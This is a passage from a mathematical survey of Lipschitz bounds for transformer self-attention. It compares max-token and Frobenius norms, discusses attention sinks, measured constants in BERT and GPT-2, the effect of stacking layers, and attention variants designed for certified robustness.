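The first sum is a weighted average of token changes, so its length is at most $\epsilon$. The second is at most $R$ times the total change of the weights, or $2\|A\|R^2\epsilon$. With $a = \|A\|R^2$ as before,

$$\|Y'-Y\|_{\max} \;\le\; \|V\|\,(1+2a)\,\|X'-X\|_{\max} .$$

For $\|V\|=1$ and $a=10$, the max-token bound is 21 at any context length. The best length-free bound in the Frobenius norm was about 242,000 for the same layer, because it contains an exponential, $e^{a}$, that is absent from the max-token bound. The max-token bound also holds unchanged with a causal mask, since the rows of a masked attention matrix still sum to one.

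For some matrices the bound is nearly exact. Let the tokens have four coordinates, let $V$ be the identity, and let $A$ be $\|A\|$ times the matrix that swaps coordinate 1 with 2 and coordinate 3 with 4. One token is at distance $R$ along axis 1, and half of the others are at each end of axis 3. The first token then has score 0 with every token, so it attends to all of them equally. Suppose the tokens at the positive end of axis 3 move by $\epsilon$ along axis 2, those at the negative end move by $\epsilon$ the other way, and the first token moves by $\epsilon$ along axis 4. The key path and the query path then each shift the first output by $a\epsilon\,(n-1)/n$ in the same direction. For $a=10$ the ratio is at least 13.3 with 3 tokens and at least 19.8 with 101, and it cannot exceed 21. The worst case for this layer therefore hardly depends on length, and it does not require a hub.

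The bound $\max(1, \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|))$ from the first section has the same origin. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, derive it for queries, keys and values that move separately. They measure the longest token by its root-mean-square coordinate and divide the scores by $d_k$. With the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the same argument multiplies the second term by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for $d_k=64$. (Their own conversion formula has only the fourth root, about 2.8. That is too small: with the query at zero and two opposite keys and values of size 1, the sensitivity to the query is already 8.)

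Kim and colleagues' bound for the distance-based attention they proposed grows like $\log n$ when the norm is the largest single coordinate, and like $\sqrt n\,\log n$ in the Frobenius norm. The logarithmic factor is the solution $t$ of $t\,e^{t+1} = n-1$. As the context grows from a thousand to a million tokens, this factor rises from 4.4 to 10.5, while $\sqrt n$ rises from 32 to 1,000.

### Converting one budget into the other

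The two norms of any sequence satisfy

$$\|X\|_{\max} \;\le\; \|X\|_F \;\le\; \sqrt n\,\|X\|_{\max} .$$

If we apply the right-hand inequality to the outputs and the left-hand one to the inputs, the max-token bound becomes $\|V\|\sqrt n\,(1+2a)$ for the Frobenius norm, which is the $\sqrt n$ bound that Yudin and colleagues give. The $\sqrt n$ comes entirely from adding up the outputs, since the bound on each output does not contain $n$.

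Going the other way is expensive. Suppose that each of 100 tokens may move by 0.01, with $\|V\|=1$ and $a=10$:

- The max-token bound limits every output's movement to $21 \times 0.01 = 0.21$. The Frobenius norm of all 100 output changes is then at most $10 \times 0.21 = 2.1$.
- In the Frobenius norm, the input budget is $\sqrt{100}\times 0.01 = 0.1$ and the bound is $\sqrt{100}\times 21 = 210$. The output changes have a combined norm of at most 21, and nothing rules out that a single output accounts for all of it.

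Using the Frobenius norm loses a factor of 10 for the whole output and 100 for one output, or $\sqrt n$ and $n$ in general. One $\sqrt n$ comes from the input budget, which also allows changes that concentrate the whole change in one token. The other comes from the bound, which has to cover all outputs even when only one matters. The sharper Frobenius bound from the previous section, $(1+a)\sqrt n + a$, lowers the 210 to 120 but still loses a factor of 57 for one output.

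Suppose a classifier uses one output position, the map from there to the class scores has Lipschitz constant 1, and the margin is 3. The max-token bound certifies that the answer is stable as long as every token moves by less than $3/(\sqrt2\times 21) \approx 0.101$. For the same network and permitted perturbations, the Frobenius route certifies a radius of only 0.001 per token.

### One token or all tokens, one output or all outputs

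The sensitivity of attention depends on how many tokens move and how many outputs are measured, which gives four cases. The table shows the sensitivity in each case when each moving token moves by $\epsilon$, the attention weights are fixed, and $V$ is the identity. The values for $n=100$ are in brackets. In the hub column, when only one token moves, that token is the hub.

| What moves | What counts | Uniform attention | Hub attention |
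|---|---|---|---|
| One token | One output | $\epsilon/n$ ($0.01\epsilon$) | $\epsilon$ ($\epsilon$) |
| One token | All outputs, Frobenius | $\epsilon/\sqrt n$ ($0.1\epsilon$) | $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$ ($10\epsilon$) |
| All tokens | One output | $\epsilon$ ($\epsilon$) | $\epsilon$ ($\epsilon$) |
| All tokens | All outputs, Frobenius | $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$ ($10\epsilon$) | $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$ ($10\epsilon$) |

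Of the two $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$ entries in the hub column, only the one for a single moving token makes the Lipschitz constant grow, because the input changes by $\epsilon$ in that case rather than $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$. If all tokens move and only one output counts, the two patterns have the same worst case.

If the weights can change as well, the rates for uniform attention stay the same, except for a token's effect on its own output. Through the key path, a single token moves another position's output by at most an additional $2a\epsilon/n$. But the query path lets a token move its own output by up to $a\epsilon$ at any length, so adding more tokens at $10$ and $-10$ to the earlier example with tokens $0, 10, -10$ would not lower its local constant of 67.

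### How one token's influence fades

Uniform attention is an extreme case, but bounded scores are enough for the $1/n$ in the first row of the table, because they keep every weight below the limit $e^{2a}/n$ from the previous section. Output $i$ is a mixture of token $j$, with a weight $w$ of at most this size, and an average of the other tokens that does not depend on token $j$ (as long as $j\neq i$). Replacing token $j$ by any other token in the ball changes $w$ and the token itself, but the output moves by at most

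$$\frac{4R\,\|V\|\,e^{2a}}{n} .$$

For $\|V\|=1$, $a=1$ and 1,000 tokens, this bound is $0.03R$. For $a=10$, it is useless below about a billion tokens because it exceeds $2R$, and two weighted averages of points in the ball are never more than $2R$ apart.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved the $1/n$ rate for whole transformers with softmax attention. Exchanging any one input symbol except the last changes the final vector at the last position by $O(1/n)$. The proof assumes that the attention scores have a bound that does not depend on $n$, that the layers, heads and parameters are the same at every length, and that the feed-forward part is Lipschitz. In each layer, the vector at the exchanged position may change by a constant amount, but every other position gives it a weight of order $1/n$. The remaining vectors change by only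 $O(1/n)$ each, and averaging them keeps the change at $O(1/n)$.

The printed proof compares the averages as if the attention weights stayed the same. Including the change in weights adds a term but does not alter the rate. The scores between unexchanged positions change by $O(1/n)$, so by the softmax inequality their weights also change by $O(1/n)$ in total, and the exchanged token's own weight is $O(1/n)$ both before and after the exchange. The constants are a bigger problem. For two layers with one head each, scores up to 1 and a feed-forward constant of 1, Hahn's formula gives about $124{,}000/n$ times the change in the symbol's input vector.

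A hub keeps its weight at every length only if the scores grow with $\ln n$, so it does not contradict Hahn's result. A token with score $c$ among $n-1 $ other tokens with score 0 receives the weight $e^c/(e^c+n-1)$. For $c=5$, the weight is 60% with 100 tokens and 1.5% with 10,000. Chiang and Cholak (2022) derive this decline in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* for a transformer that has to find the first symbol of a string. They prevent it by multiplying the scores by $\log n$, which also helped translation models handle inputs longer than those seen in training. But the scores are then no longer bounded, so the hub keeps its weight and the $\sqrt n$ sensitivity can return.

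A token with little influence on the output can still change the answer. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that decides correctly, at every length $n$, whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The answer is the sign of a number whose size, for even $n$, is $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ is a constant. With 100 tokens, flipping one bit moves this number by less than 0.0004 and still reverses the answer. The margin shrinks along with the sensitivity as $n$ grows, and a certified radius depends on the ratio of the two. A normalization layer without the stabilizing constant $\varepsilon$ can scale this number up to a size that does not depend on $n$, but Hahn's assumptions exclude such a layer.

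### Which norm fits which question

The max-token norm suits perturbations that can affect every token separately, such as rounding errors or an attacker who may shift each token vector slightly. The Frobenius norm suits a limit on the total change, such as an attacker who may alter an image by a fixed Euclidean distance and can concentrate the change in a few patches. If only one token changes, the two norms of the input change are equal, so only the way the output is measured matters. A language model's next-token prediction uses just the last position of the final layer, so the Frobenius norm of that layer's whole output overstates the risk. In earlier layers every position matters because later layers use them all, but a max-token bound limits the change at every position at once. Newhouse and colleagues train whole networks under such a norm.

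The constant is still large without $n$, since $1+2a$ is about 200 or more for a single head in the trained BERT and GPT-2 models of the previous section. The bound also needs a known $R$. For networks without normalization layers, such as the models of Newhouse and colleagues, computing the certificate requires tracking the largest possible token norm through every layer, using the norms of the weight matrices.

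The max-token bound is almost useless for discrete edits. Replacing a word can move its token by as much as $2R$. The bound then limits each output's movement to $2R\|V\|(1+2a)$, but no output can ever move further than $2R\|V\|$. Inserting or deleting a word changes $n$, and neither norm defines a distance between sequences of different lengths.

Substitutions from a fixed list, such as synonyms, need a different method. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* solves this case exactly for one output of one head along a chosen direction. If token $j$ has score $s_j$ and its value has component $h_j$ in that direction, the output exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda) > 0$. For a fixed query token, each term depends on only one word, so the method can choose the best substitute at each position separately. It repeats this for every candidate query and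 searches for the highest threshold the output can reach. With 100 positions and 10 candidates for each, there are $10^{100}$ possible texts, but the method needs only about 10,000 scores.

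## Growth measured in trained models

The worst cases so far come from sequences built by hand. To see how attention behaves on ordinary text, Castin and colleagues computed its local Lipschitz constant in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. Both have 12 attention layers with 12 heads each and represent each token with 768 coordinates. All sensitivities in this section use the Frobenius norm.

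### Text of up to 100 tokens

The researchers used text from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG_NEWS, a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they cut out ten non-overlapping excerpts, ran the model on each, and recorded the token vectors just before one attention layer. For 100 tokens, the Jacobian is a 76,800 by 76,800 matrix with almost six billion entries.

Power iteration finds the norm of the Jacobian, which is the local Lipschitz constant, without constructing the full matrix. It starts with a random change to the input, multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescales the resulting vector to length 1, and repeats. Each round amplifies the direction the Jacobian stretches most, relative to the others, until the vector points almost entirely in that direction. The factor by which the Jacobian stretches this vector is then the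 norm.

The local constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ in BERT, in BERT with a causal mask, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. From 2 to 100 tokens, $n^{1/4}$ grows by a factor of 2.7 and $\sqrt n$ by a factor of 7.1.

For the worst case, Castin and colleagues first tried gradient ascent on the local constant, which gave poor results because the constant has too many local maxima. They then used the hub arrangement from their lower-bound proof, with an eigenvector from one of the layer's heads, and the constant grew like $\sqrt n$. In the two BERT models, this growth appeared with token vectors about as long as those from real text. The random GPT-2 needed vectors of length 100 instead of the usual 27.7, and shorter ones gave slower growth. They leave open why it needed longer vectors.

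Pretrained GPT-2 was the exception mentioned earlier. Its growth could exceed $\sqrt n$ because the average length of its token vectors changed with the length of the excerpt. LayerNorm allows this because its ellipsoid has axes of different lengths. Castin and colleagues attribute the change to the learned positional encoding, a vector the model adds at each position. The score terms in the bound contain $R^2$, so token vectors that are 10% longer raise them by 21%. This effect must stop once the vectors are as long as the ellipsoid's longest axis allows.

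Measurements that end at 100 tokens give very little information about long contexts. The curves $n^{1/4}$, $3.76+\sqrt n$ and $1.66+\ln n$ all rise by the same factor between 2 and 100 tokens. If they are rescaled to agree at both ends, the second and third stay within 13% of the first over that range, and ten excerpts per length may not be enough to tell them apart. From 100 to a million tokens, however, the curves rise by factors of 10, 73 and 2.5 respectively. The second curve is a serious candidate because the query path adds a part that does not grow with $n$ to the parts that can grow like $\sqrt n$. Testing these models on longer inputs could not determine which curve is right, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and GPT-2 at most 1,024. The newer measurements on longer inputs described below are of attention weights, not Jacobians.

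### Computing the bound from the attention pattern

Attention weights are useful here because they enter the local bound of Yudin and colleagues. Apart from the factor $\|V\|$, its score term is $2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,m$, where $m$ is the largest norm of the softmax derivatives $M_i$ over all rows. Instead of computing the norm of every $M_i$, they use an upper limit that needs only the two largest weights in the row, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$:

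$$\|M_i\| \;\le\; g_1 = p_{(1)}\,\big(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}\big).$$

To prove the limit, let $z$ be the eigenvector of $M_i$ for its largest eigenvalue $\mu$, which is also the norm of $M_i$. Raising all scores equally doesn't change the attention weights, so the entries of $z$ sum to zero. Yudin and colleagues show that only the entry at the largest weight is positive. Scale $z$ so that this entry is 1. The other entries then sum to $-1$, so the average of $z$ under the row's weights, $\bar z$, is at least $p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$. The eigenvalue equation at the largest weight is $\mu = p_{(1)}(1-\bar z)$, which gives the limit.

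For the second row of the example in the first section, with weights 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, $g_1$ is 0.386 and the exact norm is 0.371. On ViT-L, a large image transformer, Yudin and colleagues found that $g_1$ exceeded the exact norm by 3.5% on average, while using the largest weight alone overshot by a factor of about 21. The norm is never below $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$, so an overshoot that large means that some rows in this model put more than 95% of their weight on one token.

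They then compared the whole bound with older ones on 5,000 ImageNet images, each cut into 196 tokens. The new bound was smaller in all heads and layers, despite its worse order in $n$. Comparing its score term with the one in their $\sqrt n$ bound, $2\sqrt n\,R^2\|A\|$, shows how both can be true. The new bound has $\|X\|^2 m$ in place of $\sqrt n\,R^2$.

If all tokens have length $R$, then $\|X\|^2$ is at most $nR^2$, and it reaches this maximum only when all tokens lie along one line. Suppose $\|X\|^2$ is a tenth of the maximum and $m = 0.25$. At 196 tokens the new term is $4.9R^2$, well below the old term's $14R^2$. The two are equal at 1,600 tokens, and at 10,000 the new term is larger, at $250R^2$ against $100R^2$. The comparison on ViT-L therefore doesn't show which bound would be better for a long document.

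The crossing point depends strongly on how the tokens are spread. For tokens in independent random directions, $\|X\|^2$ is about $R^2(1+\sqrt{n/d})^2$, which barely grows until $n$ passes the dimension $d$. ViT-L has $d = 1{,}024$, so at 196 tokens this is only $2.1R^2$. Even with $m$ at its maximum of ½, the new bound would stay tighter for such tokens up to about four million of them. Real tokens probably lie between these two cases.

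Yudin and colleagues also trained a smaller image transformer with a penalty on $\log g_1$. Their results are some evidence that the row quantity matters for the whole network. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the penalty clearly lowered the network's Jacobian norm. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8% on clean images and rose from 13.1% to 18.9% under a four-step gradient attack. Under the stronger AutoAttack, it rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, so almost every image still had an adversarial version.

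A model can lower the penalty by making its rows more uniform or by concentrating each row on one token. Concentrated rows make $g_1$ equally small whether they share a token or not, but $\|P\|$ is 1 when every row concentrates on a different token and $\sqrt n$, or 14 for 196 tokens, when they all concentrate on the same one.

### Attention sinks as hubs

Language models concentrate attention on the same token, an attention sink that is usually the first token of the text, regardless of its meaning. The attention weights in a row must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. As *FocuSFT* (2026) points out, under a causal mask only the first few tokens are visible to all later positions.

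Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token, a marker that opens the text. They also report that 80% of heads form strong sinks, meaning that their average weight on the first token is above 0.3. The second figure does not imply the first, since 80% of heads at just over 0.3 would guarantee an overall average of only 0.24. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) quote a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token receives 46.7% of attention on average over all layers and 83% in one layer.

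If the average weight on the sink is $w$, the squares of the weights in its column of $P$ sum to at least $nw^2$. Through the value path alone, with $V$ the identity, moving the sink by $\epsilon$ then moves the outputs by at least

$$w\sqrt n\;\epsilon .$$

For $w = 0.467$ this is $30\epsilon$ at 4,096 tokens, and it would be $467\epsilon$ at a million if the weight stayed the same.

Whether it does stay the same is less clear. Rizwan and colleagues trained models with only about a million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. The average weight on the first token fell from 0.316 to 0.126, while the total attention it received rose from about 31 to 98. For a head with exactly these averages, the effect of moving the sink is at least $3.2\epsilon$ at 96 tokens and $3.6\epsilon$ at 768, so this lower bound hardly grows. The square root of the total attention, which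 gives an upper bound on the effect, rises from 5.6 to 9.9, or roughly like $n^{0.28}$. That is close to the $n^{1/4}$ seen in BERT, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the first token's average weight at 96 tokens ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across the three training runs.

Stretching a model past its training length is also different from training it on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues predicted that longer training contexts produce stronger sinks, and found this in models they trained. So a model trained on long contexts may keep its hub at lengths where a stretched model loses it.

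Sinks often have small values. In one head of Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined, the opening marker had the shortest value vector of all tokens, so the head added almost nothing when it attended to the marker. Perturbing such a sink can still change the output, because the value path depends on $V\epsilon$, not on the value itself. For example, a sink at 0 with $V = 1$ has value 0, but moving it to 0.1 moves every output that reads it by almost 0.1.

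The normalization before attention does protect many models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how early layers of Llama and Qwen models add enormous values to a few coordinates of the first token, the sink. RMSNorm then divides the token's vector by its length, which leaves nearly the same vector whatever the token was. A change $\delta$ before normalization moves the normalized vector by at most $\sqrt d\,|\delta|/|h|$, where $|h|$ is the vector's length before normalization. If the sink's vector is 100 times as long as an ordinary token's, this limit is 100 times smaller, which is enough to cancel the factor $\sqrt n$ up to 10,000 tokens.

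A sink doesn't always come with this protection. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalization after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks hardly changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. A certificate for the attention layer alone can't use the protection even when it exists, because the certificate lets the normalized tokens move freely.

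### When the sink cannot move

In a causal model, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends on nothing else in the text. If the first token is always the same marker and the attacker cannot change it, the sink is a constant throughout the network. (In BERT this fails after the first layer, because there the first token reads all the others.)

When the sink is fixed, its column drops out of the value and key paths. If every other position gives the sink a weight of at least 0.8, the remaining tokens share at most 0.2 of each row. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits their value path to $0.2\sqrt n\,\|V\|$ instead of $\sqrt n\,\|V\|$, and the limit for the key path is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.45$. A sink that looks like the worst case therefore lowers both limits once it is fixed.

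An experiment by Barbero and colleagues suggests the same thing. They changed single words in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the opening marker. The model always saw this token in training, so its absence may itself explain part of the difference.

The damping does not remove the $\sqrt n$ from a certificate over the whole ball, though. Suppose a head's matrix $A$ has a negative eigenvalue $\gamma$ with unit eigenvector $u$. The hub can be placed at $Ru$ and the ordinary tokens at $-Ru$, alongside the fixed marker. Swapping these two positions changes the sign of the ordinary tokens' score with the marker but leaves their score with the hub at $|\gamma|R^2$. In at least one of the two arrangements, the hub therefore scores higher than the marker and receives most of the weight, up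 to the same kind of length limit as before. A certificate can benefit from the sink only if it covers a smaller set around actual inputs and proves that the sink keeps its weight throughout that set.

### From sampled inputs to a certificate

A certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over a set of inputs, but a local constant measured at one input gives only a lower bound for any convex set around it. Sampling more inputs can raise this lower bound but never makes it an upper bound. Power iteration that is stopped early also underestimates the true norm at the sampled input itself.

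Sampling can miss a much larger local constant very close to a sampled input. In the earlier example, the local constant was 1.4 at the tokens $1, 10, -10$ and 67 at $0, 10, -10$, so someone who sampled only the first sequence would not detect the larger value. The 500 or so excerpts behind each curve of Castin and colleagues, and the images of Yudin and colleagues, could miss larger values in the same way. The formula of Yudin and colleagues is a proven upper bound at a single input, and extending it to a region requires the largest value of each of its parts there. For $g_1$, the softmax inequality from the previous section can bound that value. Take $a = \|A\|R^2 = 10$ and let every token move by up to 0.5% of $R$ within the ball. The weights in a row then change by at most 0.1 in total, and since the changes sum to zero, no single weight changes by more than 0.05. A row with largest weights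 0.98 and 0.01 has $g_1 = 0.029$. In the region, its largest weight could fall to 0.93 and its second could rise to 0.06, so the certificate has to use 0.121, about four times as much. For the trained BERT and GPT-2 models, where $a$ is at least about 100, the same calculation covers movements of at most 0.05% of $R$.

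## Stacked layers and attention designed to limit sensitivity

A transformer stacks many attention layers, so a certificate for the whole network has to combine the layer bounds. Besides the product rule from the first section, this takes a rule for sums, which Luo and colleagues prove:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f+g)\le \mathrm{Lip}(f)+\mathrm{Lip}(g).$$

A transformer layer uses a residual connection, which adds the layer's result $f(x)$ to its input $x$. The input term has Lipschitz constant 1, so the sum $x + f(x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1+\mathrm{Lip}(f)$.

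### What happens when the bounds multiply

If each of $\ell$ attention layers has the bound $\sqrt n$, their product is $n^{\ell/2}$. For 1,024 tokens and 12 layers this is $32^{12} = 2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$. Residual connections raise each factor from 32 to 33 and the product to $1.7\times10^{18}$. Doubling the context multiplies $n^{\ell/2}$ by 64. With a margin of 3, the certified radius is about $2\times10^{-18}$, far smaller than ordinary rounding errors. (The feed-forward parts of the network contribute factors of their own, but they process each token separately, so these factors don't contain $n$.)

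*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the same product to argue that a transformer's text embedding has a finite Lipschitz constant. The size of the factors matters for a certificate, though not for that argument, and most of the $10^{18}$ is an artifact of the multiplication.

A single layer's $\sqrt n$ amplification comes from a hub. If the first layer has a perfect hub and no residual connection, all its outputs are equal, so the second layer has no hub and averages $n$ equal tokens. When the first layer's outputs all move by $\epsilon$, the second layer's outputs also move by $\epsilon$. The two layers together therefore amplify the hub's movement by $\sqrt n$, while the product rule gives a bound of $n$.

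This holds for the value path in general. With fixed weights and $V$ equal to the identity, a stack of layers multiplies the changes by $P_\ell\cdots P_2P_1$. Each matrix has nonnegative entries and rows that sum to one. Their product has the same properties, so its norm is at most $\sqrt n$ at any depth. With residual connections, each factor becomes $I+P$, which is twice a matrix of the same kind. The bound is then $2^{\ell}\sqrt n$, or about 131,000 in the example instead of $1.7\times10^{18}$.

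When the weights can change too, the max-token norm does the same job. The bound from the section on norms was $1+2a$ for $\|V\|=1$, so a layer with a residual connection has at most $2+2a$, and $\ell$ layers have at most $(2+2a)^\ell$. The context length is gone from the product. Converting to the Frobenius norm once, at the end, costs a single factor of $\sqrt n$:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;\sqrt n\,(2+2a)^{\ell}.$$

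For $a=10$, 12 layers and 1,024 tokens, this bound is $4\times10^{17}$, while multiplying the best Frobenius bounds layer by layer gives $5\times10^{30}$. Both numbers leave out the normalization and feed-forward layers, which would contribute the same factors to each. For a fixed depth and token radius, the constant of the whole stack grows no faster than $\sqrt n$.

The exponential growth with depth remains, and some of it reflects real sensitivity. If all tokens are equal and $V$ is the identity, attention returns its input, and the residual connection doubles it. Twelve such layers without normalization multiply a common shift of all tokens by 4,096. Sensitivity at ties can also compound across layers. Without a residual connection, the earlier example with tokens $0, 10, -10$ returns almost exactly $0, 10, -10$, so a second identical layer is as sensitive as the first. Changing the first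 token from 0 to 0.0001 changes its output to 0.0067 after one layer and to about 0.45 after two. This total amplification of about 4,500 matches the product of the two layers' constants of 67.

But a sequence that reproduces itself like this is a special construction. In general, a layer may be unable to produce the worst input for the next layer, and the product rule does not account for this. Kim and colleagues make the same point about simpler networks, where the product of layer constants is a valid bound but not necessarily a tight one.

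### Attention based on distance

If ordinary attention is too sensitive, one answer is to change the formula. The L2 attention of Kim and colleagues scores two tokens by the distance between their query and key:

$$P_{ij}\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|Qx_i-Kx_j|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big), \qquad Q=K.$$

In L2 attention, a token that moves away loses weight exponentially fast, even when the token attending to it is at zero. The condition $Q=K$ puts every token at distance zero from itself, so each row contains at least one score of 0, which keeps the weights of distant tokens small. Kim and colleagues prove that without this condition L2 attention has no finite Lipschitz constant either. Their proof also requires multiplying the output by an extra matrix, $Q^\top Q/\sqrt{d_k}$.

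A small calculation shows why the bound still grows like $\log n$. Take 1,001 tokens of one coordinate, with all matrices equal to 1. Put the first token at 0, 500 others at $t$ and 500 at $-t$. The variance that the first token sees is

$$\frac{1000\,t^2e^{-t^2}}{1+1000\,e^{-t^2}} .$$

It is small when $t$ is small, peaks at 4.42 when $t\approx2.33$, and is small again when $t$ is large because the weights vanish. The peak rises with $n$ because more tokens can keep a noticeable combined weight at a greater distance, and its height is exactly the logarithmic factor in the theorem of Kim and colleagues. If the first token moves up by $\epsilon$ and all the others move down by $\epsilon$, the first output rises by about $17.0\epsilon$. Their bound for the largest-coordinate norm is 18.7 here, so a better proof could lower it only slightly.

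The Frobenius-norm bound for this example is about 590. For ordinary attention with $a=10$ and about as many tokens, the sum of the three path limits was 358. L2 attention therefore doesn't necessarily have a smaller bound, but its bound has the advantage of holding for all inputs, with no radius $R$.

The growth with $n$ matters because Kim and colleagues wanted to build an invertible layer. The function $x+f(x)$ is invertible if $f$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and a simple way to guarantee this is to divide $f$ by its proven bound. At 1,001 tokens, this shrinks the attention output about 590-fold if the guarantee uses the Frobenius norm, leaving it very small next to the residual connection.

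### Attention based on angles

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, chose another formula. Their cosine attention rescales every query, key and value to a length of just under 1 before using it:

$$y_i=\nu\sum_j P_{ij}\,\hat v_j,\qquad P_{ij}\;\propto\; e^{\tau\,\hat q_i^\top\hat k_j},\qquad \hat q_i=\frac{Qx_i}{\sqrt{|Qx_i|^2+\varepsilon}},$$

with $\hat k_j$ and $\hat v_j$ defined in the same way. The scores then stay between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ for every input. The bound that they prove in the Frobenius norm has the leading term $2n(n-1)\,\nu\tau\,\|K\|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so it grows with the square of the context length.

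That square comes from the proof and not from cosine attention. Rescaling a query stretches changes by at most $\|Q\|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and likewise for keys and values. If no token moves by more than $\epsilon$, the softmax inequality from the section on norms limits the total change of a row's weights to $\tau(\|Q\|+\|K\|)\,\epsilon/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The rescaled values are at most 1 long, so the constant in the max-token norm is at most

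$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\,\big(\|V\|+\tau\|Q\|+\tau\|K\|\big),$$

with no $n$ in it, and the Frobenius constant is at most $\sqrt n$ times this. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, $\tau=12$, $\nu=1$, matrices of norm 1 and 1,024 tokens, this gives 800,000, where the published theorem gives $2.5\times10^{10}$. Even 800,000 is large, mostly because of the factor $1/\sqrt\varepsilon=1{,}000$, which applies when a query, key or value is almost zero. Newhouse and colleagues report that the official LipsFormer code sets $\varepsilon$ to zero, which may leave it with no finite bound at all.

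Qi and colleagues also change the residual connection. They multiply $f(x)$ by a small learned weight $\alpha$ before adding it to $x$. If a network has $M$ such connections, each $f$ has a constant of at most $\kappa$, and $\alpha=1/M$, the product is

$$\Big(1+\frac{\kappa}{M}\Big)^{M}\;\le\; e^{\kappa},$$

which doesn't grow with depth. But $\kappa$ includes the attention constant, and $e^{800{,}000}$ is no use to anyone. The experiments didn't follow the theorem's recipe either. The smallest model has 25 blocks, so the theorem asks for an $\alpha$ of 0.04 or less, while the best starting value that Qi and colleagues found was 0.2. Training diverged at 0.4.

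After 300 epochs on ImageNet, the design's smallest model classified 83.5% of images correctly, compared with 82.7% for the CSwin transformer on which Qi and colleagues based it. In shorter runs, cosine attention reached 81.6% and L2 attention 81.3%, while training with ordinary attention diverged. However, these runs put ordinary attention at a disadvantage because they also omitted the usual LayerNorm and learning-rate warmup.

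The ImageNet result shows that the changed formulas train well, but not that an accurate network can have a small constant. Qi and colleagues wanted stable training and limited the weight matrices only at the start, so the weights could grow afterwards.

### Limits that hold throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues did control the weights throughout. They trained a language model with 145 million parameters and, after every step, reduced any weight matrix whose norm had passed a chosen cap. They removed the normalization layers and replaced the residual connection by a weighted average,

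$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,f(x),$$

where $N=24$ is the number of residual connections. If $f$ has constant 1, so does the average, at any depth. If $f$ has constant 3, the 24 connections together have at most $(1+\tfrac{2}{24})^{24}\approx 6.8$, while plain residual connections would allow $4^{24}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$.

For the attention part they use their Theorem C.1, the length-free bound $\max(1,\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|))$ from the first section. The remaining question is how much accuracy the certificate costs. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens of internet text that the model predicts correctly:

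| Cap on the weight norms | Certified bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| none (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

The step from 10 to $10^{264}$ for a 16-fold change in the cap comes from the certificate's limit on token length. Suppose this limit grows tenfold from one attention layer to the next. The attention bound contains a product of two such lengths, so 12 layers contribute the factors $1, 10^2, 10^4, \dots, 10^{22}$, which multiply to $10^{132}$. The number of digits in this product grows with the square of the depth. With a cap of 1, the tokens never become longer, so this growth does not occur.

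Activations on real tokens are far below these lengths. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the bound is loose, which seems right, although the batch is only a sample of possible inputs.

They trained a language-model version of LipsFormer for comparison. It reached 30.1% accuracy, and they calculated a bound of $10^{130}$ for it. In this calculation they used the head dimension, 128, in place of the number of tokens in the theorem of Qi and colleagues. With 1,024 tokens, the theorem would give roughly $10^{151}$. Most of this difference again comes from the unnecessary $n^2$.

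A small bound did not visibly hurt performance on an easier task, predicting the text of Shakespeare's plays character by character. A model with a certified bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published baseline twice as deep. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned, and the two models also used different optimizers.

### Attention as a small step downhill

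Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build the limit into the layer itself. They separate the query token $x$ from the context tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ that it reads, and subtract the attention output instead of adding it:

$$x\;\mapsto\; x-\eta\sum_j P_j\,Ay_j,\qquad P_j\;\propto\; e^{x^\top Ay_j}.$$

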